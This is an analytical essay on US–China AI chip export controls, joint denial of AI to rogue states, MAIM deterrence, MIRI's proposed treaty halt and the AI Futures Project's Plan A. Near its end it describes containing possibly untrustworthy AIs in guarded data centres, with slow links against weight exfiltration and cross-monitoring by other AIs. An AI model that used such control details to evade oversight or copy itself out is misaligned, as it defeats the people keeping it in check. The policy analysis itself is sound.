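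In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review. The change covered the H200 but not Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

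The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. Shipments to China of a chip such as the H200 could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The easier review applied only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to go there first. An independent laboratory in the United States tested them, and the government collected a 25% tariff.

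In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet he had pressed his staff to approve licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing then became the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not say why or for how long.

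Until that month, Chinese companies could legally rent such chips abroad. Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries, a group under US arms embargoes that includes China. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or less than 0.05% of the computing capacity OpenAI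 had at the end of 2025. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

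The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its category for model weights. The United States has therefore tightened its controls on chips while dropping its main export control on finished models. Companies can still choose to refuse customers, as Anthropic has done since September 2025 with any company whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region.

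Congress may soon make the controls harder for a president to loosen. Lawmakers have attached three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
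- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

Beijing objected when the bills entered the defence package in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version of the package contained all three bills and that Congress was on course to pass them within days. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

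### The case for selling

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales earn money for American companies, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

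Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) sets out the argument most fully. It argues that strict controls make sense if a short delay for China would let American firms reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But in February 2026 it said that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that leading models were becoming interchangeable. If so, American firms would lose the top of the world's largest chip market under the controls, which would protect very little.

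Events since February have made that premise outdated. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software tasks models could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, so the models of a country one year behind could handle tasks only a tenth as long. The Brookings argument was conditional, and its logic favours tighter controls when progress is rapid.

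The commercial arguments do not depend on a plateau, but the revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said orders for newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering. Lost sales to China would matter more if supply caught up with demand.

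Beijing's decision to block Nvidia's H200s complicates the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. This suggests that supporters of sales are right that H200s threaten Huawei, since Beijing would otherwise have little reason to block them. But it also means that Washington cannot keep China dependent by offering to sell. American controls did not start China's push for self-sufficiency either. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 programme and the state chip fund began years before the controls.

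The case for selling to other countries is stronger. Egan warns that heavy restrictions alienate partners and encourage them to seek suppliers outside American control. She would keep the most powerful computing clusters in the United States and its closest allies, supply smaller amounts of computing power to partners such as Brazil and India, and enforce the controls on China more strictly. The new licence requirements for Brazil and Southeast Asia make that balance harder to achieve.

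### China's own draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

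The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

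The United States mainly withholds hardware, in which it and its allies are far ahead, while China's draft covers models and methods, in which China is much closer to the frontier. The exemptions leave already published Chinese weights free to circulate, but the licensing system would let Beijing stop its companies from publishing stronger ones.

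## The case for the United States and China jointly denying AI to rogue states

China is a target of export controls on AI, but it also has reasons to keep dangerous AI away from others. An engineered pathogen would spread through Chinese cities as easily as American ones, and criminals with a strong hacking model could attack Chinese banks. Supporters of joint denial think the United States and China could act on this shared interest while competing over almost everything else.

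Proponents also think neither government can keep AI from rogue states and terrorists by itself. If American firms refuse to sell chips to North Korea, a Chinese firm could sell them instead. A terrorist who finds American models too well guarded can switch to a Chinese one.

### The three levers

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the most detailed plan for denying AI to rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on how governments control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and divide it into compute security, information security and AI safeguards.

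Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would need licences and would record who bought each chip. Owners would report any resale or move, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Owners who retired chips would have to prove it, so that chips reported as scrapped did not reach the black market.

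Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to carry firmware, the software built into hardware, that can confirm their location. A trusted server could send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Pyongyang, which is more than 4,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

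Information security protects model weights from hackers and from the developer's own staff. Companies would screen employees and limit which people and machines could access the weights. AI safeguards are the refusals, filters and identity checks that companies apply to paid access. After confirming a virologist's identity, for example, a company could provide help that it would refuse to an anonymous user.

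Very little of this requires a treaty. Each government would police its own companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China should track its chips for its own safety, as nuclear powers guard their uranium. Toner doubts that these measures can contain misuse for long, even if the two governments cooperate well, because AI systems with dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper to develop.

### Deterrence between the superpowers

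The three measures target terrorists and rogue states. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for the superpowers. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm every rival, so its rivals would try to sabotage that country's project before it succeeded. They could start by spying and tampering with training runs, move on to cyberattacks against data centres and power plants, and finally use missiles. If each superpower expects this response, it has a reason not to race for sole control of superintelligence.

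Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this as a forecast that needs testing. For the forecast to hold, great powers would have to believe that a rival's superintelligence threatened their survival, and be willing to use force to stop the rival from building it.

MAIM is also in tension with nonproliferation because it requires each superpower to be able to see and damage the other's most dangerous projects, while nonproliferation requires companies to secure their models. This is one reason the paper does not propose trying to keep out a superpower's spies.

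Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has nothing comparable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research could be the red line, and that vague lines can work too. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a company could automate its AI research without outsiders knowing, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

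Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country would be about as badly off giving up a superintelligence project as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow a country determined to race, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would also reveal its intentions.

Timing is a harder problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines the conditions such a threat must meet, including that rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI systems might leave only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if those projections are wrong.

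They also reject the charge that MAIM would cause mistaken attacks, arguing that any race to superintelligence creates this danger. That is partly right, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage its rival would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

### What American and Chinese scholars propose

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Members of both delegations have written essays on misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes the opening proposals:

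- The two countries would agree on guidelines for how models handle requests about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the country with the laxest models.
- They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts.
- They would set up emergency lines, so that a group could not easily start a conflict by making its attack on one country look like the work of the other.

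The guidelines would do little about downloaded models. To cover those, the two governments would also have to agree on which weights companies may publish, and Chan does not propose that.

Michael O'Hanlon, the other American author, supports Chan's ideas but expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because computers and biology laboratories don't occupy large, distinctive sites. He also proposes screening people who order synthetic DNA. He doubts these measures will be enough while the great powers use advanced technology against one another, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a political settlement.

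The Chinese authors, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, agree that the threat is shared and that cooperation is possible. They differ from the Americans mainly over restricting technology. Qi wants small, practical steps that do not hold back poorer countries, and calls for "global capacity-building, not technological exclusion". Zheng opposes "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and thinks a deal between two countries would be too narrow, since attackers could go to whichever third country had the weakest rules. He would start with talks between the two governments and extend any agreement through the United Nations.

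None of the four proposes keeping chips from rogue states, but Zheng supports limiting non-state actors' access to "enabling inputs", which could include chips. He might therefore accept a ban on supplying terrorists, though he seems much less likely to accept a blacklist of countries.

Official talks have stayed close to this agenda. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the governments planned a protocol in May to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described plans in November to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Chips have been harder to discuss. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out export controls when American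 officials proposed the system in September.

### How Washington and Moscow did it

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in cooperating to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, during a rivalry at least as bitter. At first, both had helped their allies, with the United States stationing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe and the Soviet Union giving China technical help until the two fell out. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both became more difficult allies.

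The superpowers negotiated through a disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two sides had not yet agreed on it.

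The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks later. The US Senate put off its vote until 1969, but the treaty took effect in 1970. Its members made it permanent in 1995, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) recounts.

The superpowers could not simply order everyone else to sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that the rules had to serve the core interests of states without nuclear weapons, and that many of those states could do without a bomb only if a superpower protected them. The treaty therefore offered a bargain:

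- Countries that had not tested a bomb before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections.
- The five that had tested one promised not to help others get nuclear weapons.
- Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology agreed to share it.
- All members, including the five, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with a form of bookkeeping. Inspectors add what a plant received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they measure. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105. If inspectors measure 103, the operator has to explain the missing 2. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved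 material between visits.

This method works only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq hid a weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

Suppliers also had to stop undercutting one another. In 1974 the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries, published a list of equipment that members would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections. That year India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Soviet Union, the United States and five other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for sales.

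The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. American intelligence confirmed the finding, and Western pressure led South Africa to call off the test. South Africa still built six bombs, which it later dismantled. The Soviet Union also pressed North Korea into joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising it reactors in return. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

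In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the regime needed both a bargain with most countries and a cartel between the superpowers. Punishing a country is a burden, so the superpowers could sustain the regime only if most countries complied willingly. If the benefit of a working regime is ten times the burden of policing one country, the superpowers would gain from policing five countries but lose from policing twenty. The superpowers also had to act together, because otherwise one could win over a country that the other was punishing.

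Coe and Vaynman found support for this theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it. Unlike earlier researchers, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 30 countries have explored building these weapons, and nine have them today.

They trace the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees, arguing that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States and Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany mattered more. On either account, the superpowers cooperated closely only after something had frightened them, whereas supporters of joint AI denial are asking Washington and Beijing to cooperate before a similar scare.

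### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear comparison works best for advanced chips, which few firms make and inspectors can count. Chip accounting should be even more exact than plutonium accounting, since chips have serial numbers and some plutonium gets left behind in the pipes of processing plants.

Unlike stolen plutonium, stolen model weights don't show up as missing from the owner's inventory, because the thief takes only a copy. Once a model is public, no supplier can block access to it by refusing a sale. The nuclear precedent is therefore little help against terrorists who download a model.

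Peaceful nuclear technology was also easier to share safely than AI hardware is. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically uses about 90%, so inspectors can tell fuel from weapons material. A hospital and a hacking unit can use the same AI chip, so a promise to share AI hardware would give away more than the NPT's promise of nuclear energy did.

The greatest difference from nuclear nonproliferation is the relationship between the two leading powers. The Soviet Union had its own uranium, reactors and bombs, so American export controls did not threaten its status as a nuclear power. China is short of advanced chips partly because the United States withholds them. The United States would be asking China to help enforce controls on others while China remained the main target of similar controls.

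Even cooperation between the nuclear superpowers has faltered in recent years, according to a brief by Petrovics (2026) for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint.

### A joint rule for North Korea

North Korea should be the easiest case, because a ban already exists on paper. In December 2017, China and Russia voted with the United States for UN Security Council Resolution 2397, which bars all UN members from supplying North Korea with goods in customs categories that include computers and chips. A joint AI rule would mostly add ways to enforce that ban.

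Suppose a North Korean agent uses a front company in Malaysia to order 125 servers with eight Nvidia chips each, or 1,000 chips in all. The agent plans to ship them to the Chinese port of Dalian and then truck them across the border at Dandong. A rule based on the measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* would impose requirements on everyone along the route.

| Who | What the rule would ask |
|---|---|
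| United States | Review the licence, have officials visit the Malaysian data centre, and warn Beijing about suspicious buyers |
| China | Apply the same rules to Huawei's chips, search cargo at Dandong, and prosecute Chinese brokers and bankers who help |
| Chipmakers and server makers | Find out who owns the buyer, record serial numbers, and check the chips' location after delivery |
| Malaysia | Require permission to re-export the chips, admit inspectors, and hold suspicious shipments |
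| Cloud companies | Refuse to rent the same computing power to North Korean front companies |

Location checks would work well for most of the journey, because the servers' replies would slow down or stop if the servers left Malaysia. The checks would be less useful at the end, because Dandong is across a river from the North Korean city of Sinuiju, and a timing check accurate to within tens of kilometres cannot show which bank a chip is on. Chinese officials would have to inspect data centres near the border in person, and Washington would have to trust their reports.

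Tracking chips elsewhere in China would also be difficult because many of the Nvidia chips there arrived in breach of American export controls, and their owners would not want to register them if the US government could see the list. The Chinese government could keep the list private and report only missing chips, or the United States could promise not to punish past smuggling, though that promise would reward people who broke American law.

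Remote shutdown would be even harder to agree on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Beijing is unlikely to accept American chips that Washington could turn off, even if the stated purpose were to stop North Korea. Beijing would more easily accept a chip that only reported its location to a Chinese authority, but that would leave enforcement to China.

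Washington would also have reservations about sharing warnings, because telling Beijing that a company is a North Korean front could reveal how American intelligence found out. Officials could limit this risk by passing on only the company's name and shipment details, but Beijing might decline to act without the evidence.

### Allies, partners and everyone else

The North Korean plan could also fail because of Russia, which borders North Korea and receives weapons and troops from it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. If chips can reach North Korea through Russia, China would have to treat Russia, its closest major partner, as a smuggling route.

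Beyond North Korea, the two governments would struggle to agree on whom to deny. The American arms-embargo list includes Russia and Iran, both partners of China. They also disagree about terrorist groups. China blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement for attacks in Xinjiang, but the United States removed the group from one of its terrorist lists in 2020, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. American companies could not safely share user data under Chan's proposal if Beijing might use it to find dissidents. The two governments could share technical details of attempted attacks without names, but that would do less to catch the attackers.

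The United States has also made exceptions for its friends. It opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme but wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the American objections, "We will now set that aside for the time being." Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, suspects that the United States would have pressed Israel and South Africa harder if they had been less useful. Governments enforcing an AI rule would face the same temptation whenever a partner resold chips or let a sanctioned customer rent them. Macdonald also asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and leaves the question open.

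China itself once rejected such an arrangement. It denounced the NPT as a superpower conspiracy and did not join until 1992. India has never joined, objecting that the treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. India, Brazil or the Gulf states could make a similar complaint about a US–China rule on AI, and several of them have the money to build large data centres. If many such countries refused to cooperate, enforcement could become too expensive, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

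Winning them over would probably take an offer like the one in the NPT. Washington and Beijing could provide reliable access to chips and models, along with help defending against attacks, which would partly address Qi's concern about exclusion. But the NPT also committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards giving up their own weapons, and many countries complain that those powers have not kept that promise. Joint denial would restrict third parties while leaving the two leaders free to build more powerful AI.

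## The case for a treaty that slows the leaders too

Joint denial would keep AI chips from North Korea while American and Chinese companies continued working towards superintelligence. For people who worry mainly about losing control of AI, this leaves out the most dangerous projects. North Korea is far from the frontier, while American companies are the most likely to build a superintelligence first, with Chinese companies not far behind. A misaligned system would threaten everyone, whoever built it.

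Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would go on without him. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe this as a collective action problem, in which companies that fear the outcome keep racing because stopping alone would not prevent it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

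Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI and share its pessimism, but their argument requires only a 10% chance of human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Those are opinions about an event with no precedent, and most respondents gave lower odds. Still, governments make nuclear plants guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Somebody who put the risk at 2% could also reasonably support a treaty, if it did not require too much sacrifice. They concede that the sacrifices would be large, since the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses.

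MIRI proposes a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a slower race under joint supervision.

### MIRI's halt

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and define forbidden research. The head of this body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

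The limits depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer shares code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above MIRI's limit. Companies could keep running those models but not train new ones as large. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because training methods may improve and nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical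 technology and self-driving cars.

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

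The size of the cluster follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore finish a permitted run of 10²² operations in just over a week, but would need about two years for a banned run of 10²⁴.

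Better training methods would weaken this limit, as they do any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in just over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and the undeclared cluster could train in a week a model that would take it two years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

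The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, and without them the chip limits would stop working within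 a few years.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Inspectors would be at the declared data centres continuously, using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If they could not tell whether chips were being used for forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Because of these vetoes, Washington and Beijing would have to depend heavily on their own spies to watch each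 other. MIRI expects them to do so, and its draft has members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If a country broke the rules, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed or there was no time to try them, a member could take what the draft calls protective actions, such as sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

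A member could take such action on "credible evidence" without asking the council first. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The council would review each attack afterwards, but an attacker that sat on the council could block an unfavourable finding. The promise not to retaliate might hold if the target was a small country, but it is hard to imagine China keeping it after an American strike on a Chinese data centre.

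Leaving would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI wants to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty.

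The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work, and the world has good controls on misuse. Lifting them would take an amendment, which the council would have to approve unanimously, so either Washington or Beijing could keep them in place.

Scher and colleagues know that no government is ready to sign this treaty. They sketch a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. The two governments would then exchange confidential lists of their most powerful systems and data centres each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing inspections on each other.

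### Countries that stay outside the halt

A country that refused to join would lose most of its access to hardware. Members would not sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need approval to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

A country that stayed outside the treaty could still rent computing power from data centres in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues say members could withdraw this access too if necessary. A country that joined could own and even manufacture AI chips under supervision. This is the main incentive to sign, along with security guarantees and access to shared AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country.

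The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose a Gulf state doesn't join the treaty and trains an Arabic-language model for its banks and schools, using as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. It hasn't broken any promise, and its model is far weaker than those already on sale elsewhere. Under the draft, members could still impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, destroy the data centre.

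Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every country. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that never signed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. MIRI argues that an AI treaty could not survive even one such exception. If MIRI is right, harsh treatment of outsiders is unavoidable, but it makes the halt much more coercive than a joint ban on selling chips to North Korea.

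### Plan A: a slower race under joint supervision

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story about the years up to 2040. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted how a race to superintelligence might go wrong, while the new one, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

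The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as they would in real life. By the 2028 presidential election AI has become the main issue, and in 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works in his unofficial account, *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two governments first take joint control of new chips. They tell the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both send auditors to the factories. They then use sales records and data centres' enormous power consumption to find existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The authors expect these steps to account for nearly all the world's AI chips.

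Meanwhile the world stops all new training. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, training resumes only after long negotiations, under a system called Total Research Transparency. AI companies must publish their training methods and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights private, partly because a secret project could use a published model to speed up its own research.

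From the early 2030s the two countries let AI improve again, up to a ceiling on capabilities that they raise together and at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them worldwide. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips, while the governments hold back research into better methods. They reason that a secret project could copy a new method but not a data centre full of chips.

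In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches the level of the most brilliant human experts, and the two countries stop raising it. They then set very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. A model with ten trillion one-byte weights, for example, would take about 25 years to copy at 100,000 bits per second. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander says that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before anyone builds one.

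In the story, the governments are confident by 2040 that the AIs share human aims. They give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence begins soon afterwards. Alexander calls that timing a storytelling convenience. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure.

Other countries get a better offer than under MIRI's treaty. If they follow the rules, they receive data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth from AI. But they have very little say, and Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He also says including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country acting alone could do much with AI. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's estimate that a third country could catch up with a paused United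 States and China in a couple of years.

Plan A is slow only by comparison with an uncontrolled race. Under the plan, Americans receive a yearly payment from the profits of AI, which rises from $25,000 each in 2033 to the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, regards such fast growth as one of the better targets for criticism, but he does not think the case for the deal depends on it. He is probably right, since the argument for slowing down concerns how fast AI improves, not how fast people get rich from it.

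### Why Plan A does not stop for good

The AI Futures Project compares five strategies, which it labels with letters:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China slow down together under a deal that each can check.
- **Plan B:** The United States sabotages rival projects to give itself more time.
- **Plan C:** The leading American developers spend their lead over China on safety.
- **Plan D:** Everyone races to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on this path.
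- **Plan S:** Governments shut down frontier development, much as MIRI proposes.

Under Plan C, the leader uses its lead to slow down, a step missing from Anthropic's case for export controls. But the lead is now only several months, and Plan C offers no more time once it is gone. Plan B could last longer, but it risks war. Only Plans A and S gain the extra time through a rival's agreement.

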